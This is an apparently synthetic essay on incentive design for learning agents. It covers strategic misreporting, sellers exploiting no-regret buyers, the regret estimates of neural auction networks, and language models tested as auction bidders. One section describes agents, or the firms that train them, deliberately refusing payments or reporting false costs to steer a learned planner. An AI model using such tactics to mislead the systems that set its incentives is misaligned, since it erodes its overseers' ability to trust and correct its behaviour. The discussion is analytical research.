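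However, they assume that workers care only about the current payment. A worker who looked ahead could pretend to be less accurate. If one of the two workers with 90% accuracy deliberately gave the wrong label for one image in eight, their apparent accuracy would drop to 80% and the rate of agreement to 74%. An organiser that believed this would have to raise the payment from 5/32 to 5/24 to cover the cost of looking at the images. The worker could then label honestly again and earn 0.133 per image instead of 0.1, at least until the organiser noticed the improvement.

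The simulation does not test this strategy. Han and colleagues programmed all three agents to be honest and checked at each stage whether any of them could have gained by lying in a single round. None could have in any of the 1,000 runs of a million rounds each.

### When the designer exploits the learner

A designer can also exploit the way agents learn. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm, such as multiplicative weights, which mostly picks the bids that have earned the most so far. The seller gives objects away early to attract high bids, then raises the price.

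Suppose a buyer values each of 2,000 objects at 0.5 and may bid 0 or 1. For the first 1,000 rounds, anyone who bids 1 gets the object for free, so this bid builds up a total payoff of 500. After that, a bid of 1 wins at a price of 1, and the buyer loses 0.5 each time. But the total for that bid stays above zero almost until the end, so the buyer keeps bidding 1. The seller collects nearly 1,000, the full value of the objects to the buyer. The buyer ends up with almost nothing and no regret, since always bidding 0 would also have earned nothing. If it had switched to bidding 0 when the price rose, it would have kept the 500.

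A seller that knew the valuation could have earned the same by charging 0.5 throughout. The scheme is more useful to the seller if the buyer's valuation changes from round to round. For valuations uniform between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 per round. Braverman and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of the scheme can earn almost the average valuation, which is 0.5 per round, and that the same scheme works for any distribution. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers.

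A buyer that never bids above its valuation is safer, but the seller can still exploit it with a pay-your-bid auction whose reserve price falls over time. Suppose the buyer can bid 0.5 or 0.9, and consider only the rounds in which its valuation is 1. While the reserve price is 0.9, a bid of 0.9 earns 0.1 per round. If the reserve price drops to 0.5 after 1,000 such rounds, a bid of 0.5 would earn 0.5 per round, but the buyer keeps bidding 0.9 for another 250 rounds, until the lower bid's total payoff catches up. Meanwhile, the seller can sell at 0.5 in the rounds when the buyer's valuation is too low for it to bid 0.9.

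The seller's revenue depends heavily on which algorithm the buyer uses. Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret algorithm against which the seller can earn no more than by charging the best fixed price every time.

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, criticise the usual model of no-regret agents. An agent with no regret does well against the prices it actually saw. But if its actions affect later prices, it should compare its payoff with what it would have earned by acting differently and therefore seeing different prices. The usual model assumes that the agent is clever enough to avoid ordinary regret but doesn't realise that this is the wrong goal.

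The proposed solution is a designer that ignores the agent's past responses. In the main example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. After each decision, both learn whether the drug was good. The company bases its next trial on the quality of past drugs, not on the regulator's past decisions. The regulator therefore cannot obtain more informative trials by withholding approval, and the two kinds of regret become the same. Under some conditions on the game, if the regulator makes consistent use of whatever it knows, the company does nearly as well over time as it would with the best single trial design.

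### Agents that could steer a learned planner

A planner such as MetaGrad learns from the agents' responses, so it cannot ignore them. Each agent, however, updates its behaviour to increase its reward under the current incentives, without accounting for how that behaviour will change them. The agents are short-sighted in this sense, even though they plan ahead within an episode.

Suppose an agent loses 1 by pulling the lever in Escape Room, and no other agent can pull it. The planner offers 1.1 and raises the payment by 0.1 after every refusal, up to a limit of 2. A short-sighted agent accepts at once and gains 0.1 per episode. An agent that gives each episode 80% of the weight of the one before waits for 1.4, and one that gives it 90% waits for 1.9. Over 100 episodes, an agent that weights all episodes equally gains 91 by waiting for a payment of 2, compared with 10 for accepting the first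 offer. The door stays shut for the nine episodes in which it refuses. A planner that assumed the agent refuses only payments too small to cover its loss would also conclude that the agent loses at least 1.9 by pulling.

MetaGrad predicts the agent's next learning step rather than simply raising its payments after a refusal. If the agent's training also took future payments into account, this prediction would miss part of the agent's motive. And if the planner could rely only on observed behaviour, the agent could mislead it just as the patient buyer misleads a seller.

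Yang and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because none of their agents gains anything by influencing later updates. In the AI Economist, the workers who alternated between high and low incomes were exploiting the shape of the tax schedule, which they could do without influencing what the planner learns.

Steering is more likely in the future market that Yang and colleagues imagine, where firms release their own agents. Even if an agent considers only the current episode, the firm that trains it can plan further ahead. The firm could give the agent a false cost for pulling the lever, much as Kolumbus and Nisan's users give their bidding agents false valuations. The agent would then hold out for a higher payment.

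The work on pricing suggests that the planner could test incentives on a fixed schedule and then leave them unchanged for a long time, so that an agent would lose by misbehaving during the tests. But this works only with impatient agents.

Amin and colleagues note that buyers have no incentive to lie when each appears only once and the seller learns only from earlier buyers. A planner with many similar agents could likewise do better by setting each agent's payment using only what it has learned from the others. An agent could then not raise its own payment by refusing, but a firm that owned several agents could still use one to raise the payments of the rest.

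## Testing truthfulness in a simulation

Yang and colleagues' third reason for setting incentive compatibility aside is that they use simulations to study changing behaviour, not equilibria. This is a fair objection to Bayesian incentive compatibility, which describes an equilibrium. But dominant-strategy incentive compatibility holds however other agents behave, so it applies equally to agents that are still learning.

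Suppose three bidders have valuations drawn uniformly between 0 and 12, and two of them, halfway through training, report half their valuations. Under a second-price rule, a third bidder with valuation 10 still does best by reporting 10. It always wins, pays 4 on average and gains 6. In the sale where the winner pays two thirds of its report, honesty was best on average against honest rivals. Against these rivals, reporting 10 earns the bidder 3.33, while reporting 6 also always wins and earns 6. The bidder can gain 2.67 by misreporting only because its rivals are not honest.

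Yang and colleagues also care more about equilibria than their third reason suggests. They write in their method section that the ideal way to judge a set of incentives is by how agents behave after they have finished learning under it, although MetaGrad does not require agents to finish learning first.

### Truthful in one round but not in many

A dominant strategy is the best reply to any fixed set of rival reports. If the same bidders meet again, a bidder's report in one auction may change what rivals report in the next, so truthful reporting may no longer be best even if it is a dominant strategy in each auction on its own.

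Suppose two bidders, A and B, value each of a long series of objects at 10, and the seller uses a second-price rule. If both always bid 10, the price is 10 and neither gains anything. But suppose A bids 0 in odd rounds and 10 in even rounds for as long as B bids 0 in even rounds, and switches to always bidding 10 if B ever bids more than 0 in an even round. If B bids 10 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, it gains 10 every second round, an average of 5 per round. If B always bids truthfully, it gains 10 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

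Separate sales can also affect one another through the bidders' valuations, as Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*. Suppose a bidder values a pair of objects at 10 and either one alone at nothing, and the seller auctions them one after the other. If the bidder expects the second object to cost 4, winning the first is worth 6 to it. If it expects the second to cost 7, winning the first is worth only 3. Its best bid in the first auction therefore depends on what it expects others to bid in the second. A designer that changes its rules between rounds has a similar effect.

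A simulation can measure both whether agents could gain by lying and whether they tell the truth, which are separate questions. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the low bidder could not gain from any false bid in a single auction, yet it never settled on the true bid.

### Searching for the best lie

Researchers who design auctions with neural networks have had to measure the gain from lying, because their mechanisms are only approximately truthful. A mechanism is approximately truthful if no participant can gain more than some small amount $\epsilon$ by misreporting. Dube defines this gain as an average over the other participants' types, assuming that they report honestly, and proposes that platforms keep estimating it from samples instead of proving a bound once.

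One of the best-known neural-network auctions is RegretNet, which Paul Dütting, Zhe Feng and others introduced in 2019. Its purpose is to find auctions that bring in as much revenue as possible, a problem that nobody has solved in general even for two bidders and two objects. As Curry and colleagues explain, one part of the network turns the bids into an allocation. Another part charges each bidder a fraction of the value it reported for what it receives, so an honest bidder never pays more than its valuation. Nothing in this structure makes honesty the best policy. Instead, the training rewards revenue and penalises the gain from misreporting,

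$$\max_{r}\; u_i\big(v_i,(r,v_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(v_i,(v_i,v_{-i})\big),$$

where $u_i$ is bidder $i$'s payoff after payment, $v_i$ its true valuations, $r$ its report and $v_{-i}$ the others' reports. This literature calls the gain "regret", but it differs from the regret of a no-regret algorithm, which compares an agent's past payoffs with those of a fixed action.

This measure is stricter than Dube's because it lets the bidder choose its lie after seeing the others' reports. The sale at two thirds of the reported valuation, for example, passes Dube's test but not this one.

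With ten objects and 1,000 possible bids for each, a bidder has $10^{30}$ possible reports, far too many to try. Programs search for a good lie as follows:

1. Hold the auction's rules and the other bidders' reports fixed.
2. Pick a number of random false reports as starting points.
3. Change each of them in small steps, always in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff fastest.
4. Keep the report with the highest payoff and subtract what honesty would have earned.

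A search for a bidder's most profitable lie may miss it by stopping too early, or by starting in the wrong place and settling on a lie that is only better than similar ones. The bidder could use any lie the search finds, so the search can understate the gain from lying but never overstate it.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. ALGnet, a successor to RegretNet, came with a search that used 300 starting points and 300 steps. For three bidders and ten objects, with valuations between 0 and 1 for each object, this search found an average gain of 0.0016. With 2,000 steps, the same search found 0.0047.

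A check that needed much less computation also exposed the problem. You et al. let a bidder lie about only one object at a time, so that a program could try all 1,000 bids for each object. The best of these lies gained the bidder 0.0022. The original search was supposed to cover every possible lie, but it missed even this simple one.

They then used the best lies about single objects, separately and combined, as starting points for the full search. For five bidders and ten objects, this took 1.2 hours and found about the same gain as a search from 1,000 random starting points that took 217 hours. They repeated the test on three networks, adding random starting points for RegretFormer. These are the results for three bidders and ten objects:

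| Network | Revenue | Gain from lying, original search | Gain from lying, improved search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's search was thorough, and its figure held up. RegretFormer's search had used a single starting point and understated the gain from lying by a factor of about 70. If every object went to the bidder who valued it most, the total value would average 7.5. A revenue of 6.18 would leave at most 0.44 for each honest bidder, so a bidder could increase its gain substantially by lying. The network's higher revenue therefore depends on bidders being honest despite a strong incentive to lie.

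Even an accurate average of the gains from lying can be misleading. If one bidder in a thousand could gain 1 by lying and the rest could gain nothing, the average would be only 0.001. Curry and colleagues warn that the usual tests may miss such rare cases altogether. They also warn that a small incentive to lie can cause a large change in behaviour. If reporting 2 earns 0.001 more than truthfully reporting 10, a bidder that maximises its payoff will report 2.

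### Menus that make honesty best

Some networks avoid the search by offering a menu. RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues designed for sales to a single bidder, learns a menu of bundles and prices that always includes the option of getting nothing and paying nothing. The bidder reports its valuations, and the mechanism picks the best option for the bidder according to that report.

Suppose the menu offers object A for 5, object B for 6 and both for 9. A bidder who values A at 4 and B at 7 would lose 1 by buying A, gain 1 by buying B and gain 2 by buying both. If it reports its values honestly, it gets both. Lying could only get it another option from the same menu, and no other option is better. Training can change the bundles and prices, but the bidder still can't do better by lying.

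With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids but not on its own. A second-price auction, for example, offers each bidder the object at the highest rival bid. With several objects, two bidders may choose options that contain the same object, and rationing the objects afterward would give bidders a reason to lie again.

GemNet, which Tonghan Wang and colleagues published in 2024, solves this in two stages. It first trains the menus with a penalty for conflicting choices. A second program then adjusts the prices until no conflict remains at any point on a grid of valuations, with enough margin to rule out conflicts at valuations between those points. According to Curry and colleagues, the result is exactly truthful and earns more than earlier truthful networks, but the price adjustment takes a lot of computation.

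A planner in a simulation could use the same principle by offering each agent a menu that the agent's own report cannot affect and picking the agent's favourite option from it. Truthfulness within a single round would then need no test. An agent could still gain by lying if its report in one round changes its menu in a later one.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Many real auctions are not meant to be truthful. The US Treasury, for example, sold bills under a pay-your-bid rule for decades, starting in 1929. For such auctions, a more useful test is how much a bidder could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If no bidder can gain more than $\epsilon$, the strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

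Pieroth and Sandholm estimate this gain from a sample of rival bids. Suppose a bidder with valuation 0.8 bids 0.6 in a first-price auction, and its rival's bids are uniform between 0 and 1. The program calculates the average profit against the sample for every bid on a grid, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The bid of 0.6 earns about 0.12 and the best bid, 0.4, earns about 0.16, so the estimated gain is 0.04.

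This estimate has two sources of error. The sample may not be typical, but four times as many samples roughly halve that error. The best bid may also lie between two points on the grid. This matters because a bidder's payoff can jump when its bid passes a rival's. Pieroth and Sandholm show that if two bids are at most $w$ apart, their average payoffs over $N$ samples differ by at most

$$\frac{N-k}{N}\,L\,w + \frac{2k}{N}.$$

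Here $k$ is the largest number of samples that can have a jump close to any one bid, and $L$ limits how fast the payoff changes between jumps. Payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1. With 10,000 rival bids spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of 0.01, $k$ is about 200. If $L$ is 1, the bound is about 0.05. A grid ten times finer reduces it to about 0.005.

Adding both error bounds to the estimate gives an upper limit on the gain that holds with high probability. A search for good lies cannot provide such a limit. But the method requires that rival bids don't bunch together, so Pieroth and Sandholm assume that bids rise with valuations, neither too fast nor too slowly. A reserve price or a budget can break this assumption by leading bidders with different valuations to make the same bid. In a simulation where agents choose from a short list of bids, the program can try every bid.

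### Retraining one agent

In a simulated economy, an agent's strategy is a whole policy, so there is no list of bids to try. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to search for a better policy instead, a method that Pieroth and Sandholm credit to a 2020 paper by Timbers and colleagues. For an incentive designer, the test could run as follows:

1. Stop the simulation at the moment of interest and record each agent's average reward.
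2. Freeze the planner's rules and the policies of all agents except one.
3. Train that agent again from several starting points, including its current policy.
4. Record how much its average reward rises under the best policy it finds.

The agents do not need to have reached an equilibrium. Suppose that halfway through training, three of the five agents in Escape Room are pulling the lever, although the door needs only two, and the planner pays 1.1 per pull. If one of the three trains again while the other four stay frozen, it learns to go to the door, and its reward rises by 9.9, from 0.1 to 10. Once exactly two agents pull, no agent can gain by changing its action. A researcher could plot the gain from retraining one agent throughout a run to see whether the agents were approaching an equilibrium.

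This version tests obedience, since the retrained agent can change what it does. To test honesty, the researcher would let it change only what it reports. In the version of Escape Room with private costs, if the planner paid each puller 2, the test should show that the agent with a cost of 0.5 gains 8.5 by claiming a cost of 5.

Like the search for false bids, retraining gives only a lower bound. If an agent finds no profitable lie, it may not have trained for long enough. Results from You et al. suggest using many starting points and including lies that a person would think of, such as claiming the highest possible cost.

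Freezing the other agents also prevents them from reacting, and such reactions made it profitable for Kolumbus and Nisan's users to exaggerate their valuations in a second-price auction. To capture these reactions, a researcher would have to rerun the whole simulation with one agent following false instructions while the planner and the other agents continue to learn, then score the result by that agent's true reward. Trying ten reports for one agent, with eight runs each, would take 80 full simulations. Because Yang and colleagues are interested in dynamics, they have good reason to run this test despite the extra computation, since an analysis of single rounds would miss such gains.

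Dube measured how much users gain by lying about their valuations when a language model bids for them. Dube tested models from five providers and capped their bids. A cap can reward lying. Suppose the best bid is half of the user's valuation, but the cap limits bids to 40% of the valuation the user reports. A user with a valuation of 8 wants to bid 4, but an honest report allows only 3.2. Reporting 10 raises the limit to 4. With every model, users could gain by overstating their valuations.

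### How language models bid

Researchers can test whether agents bid truthfully by comparing their bids with their valuations. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions with three language-model bidders, whose valuations were whole numbers from 0 to 49. Each model received the rules and its own valuation, wrote a short plan and then bid. Unlike the Q-learners, these models did not learn from repeated auctions, so they had to work out the best bid from the rules.

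All four models bid too little on average, by between 0.5 and 5.3. Some bids were 10 to 20 below the valuation. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the valuation to leave room for profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o planned to underbid about as often under first-price, second-price and third-price rules, which suggests that it underbid out of habit rather than in response to the payment rule.

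These mistakes can have little effect on a bidder's earnings. A bidder with a valuation of 30 who bids 24.7 against two truthful rivals loses about 0.31 on average, out of a possible gain of 3.75. A researcher therefore has to look at the bids themselves to detect such mistakes.

Untruthful bids can also go undetected if only the outcome is checked. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two language models. One model bid its exact valuation every time. The other bid its exact valuation in only 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. In every auction, the object still went to the bidder who valued it most.

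### An auction whose best strategy is obvious

Zhu and colleagues also ran the auction with an ascending clock. The price starts at zero and rises in steps of 0.50, and at each step every bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. A bidder who stays until the price reaches its valuation gets essentially the same result as if it had bid truthfully in a sealed second-price auction.

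The economist Shengwu Li argued in 2017 that the clock auction is easier to play because it is obviously strategy-proof. A mechanism has this property if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing.

In a clock auction with a rising price, a bidder can see what to do without thinking about its rivals. Suppose its valuation is 10 and the clock shows 6. Leaving now guarantees that it gains nothing, and planning to stay until 10 can do no worse. Once the price has passed 10, leaving still gains it nothing, but staying can only lead to a loss or to nothing.

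In a sealed auction, bidding 10 also gains the bidder zero at worst, but bidding 8 gains 10 at best, if both rivals bid zero. To see that 10 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each combination of rival bids. The sealed auction is therefore truthful but not obviously truthful.

| Model | Average bid minus valuation, sealed auction | Average leaving price minus valuation, clock |
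|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock reduced the average error for every model, though only slightly for Gemini. The bidders did not see when their rivals dropped out, so the improvement did not come from extra information about those rivals.

Designers cannot always use this method. For example, the usual truthful procedure for matching pupils to schools has an obviously strategy-proof version only if the schools' priorities meet certain conditions.

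Errors in the sealed auction also fell when Zhu and colleagues told the models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay. The average size of the error dropped from 3.20 to 1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated what the models had been told. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but did not noticeably improve the bids. A model's plan is therefore a poor test of whether it bids truthfully.

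### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Zhu and colleagues chose the four in the table because those models still made enough mistakes to study. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard rules, these newer models' bids differed from their valuations by only 0.03 on average, and many of the models' plans included a proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

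However, two of these models bid wrongly when the researchers reworded the rules. In the new version, the researchers called the highest rival bid the "price to win" and said that the winner would pay it. The auction was the same, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to 8.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 2.2. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, two thirds of the valuation with three bidders, but applied it to this second-price auction. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully. Researchers who rely on truthful bidding should therefore test for it under several wordings.

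### Language models as stand-ins for people

A model that bids truthfully may be a poor substitute for a person. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared five models with human bidders. They had no individual human bids, so they reconstructed likely ones from the averages and percentages in published experiments. They measured how far bids were from the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

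| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

In the second-price auctions, people and models tended to err in opposite directions. In the human experiment, 67% of bids were above the bidder's valuation and 6% were below it. Most of the models that made substantial errors bid too little, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the exception.

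GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors in the auctions that people find harder. Their errors were larger in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and larger with sealed bids than with a clock, although two of the models completed too few auctions with some versions of the clock to allow a comparison. GPT-5-mini made almost no errors in either auction in the table, so its errors are no guide to which one people would find harder. But it made substantial errors when the object was worth the same unknown amount to every bidder.

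This matters for the two uses that Yang and colleagues have in mind. If a simulation represents a future market of AI systems, the researcher should test the systems that will take part, and near-perfect bidding is a useful finding. If the agents represent people, a weaker model may be more informative about which rules people will struggle with, but not about the size or direction of their errors.

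Shah and colleagues also used GPT-4o to study the timing of bids in simulated online auctions. With a fixed closing time, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids extended the auction, this happened in only 2 of 30. Researchers had seen the same difference between eBay, which had a fixed closing time, and Amazon's early auctions, which extended theirs. The object is worth the same to a bidder under either closing rule, so comparing final bids with valuations would not have revealed this difference in timing.
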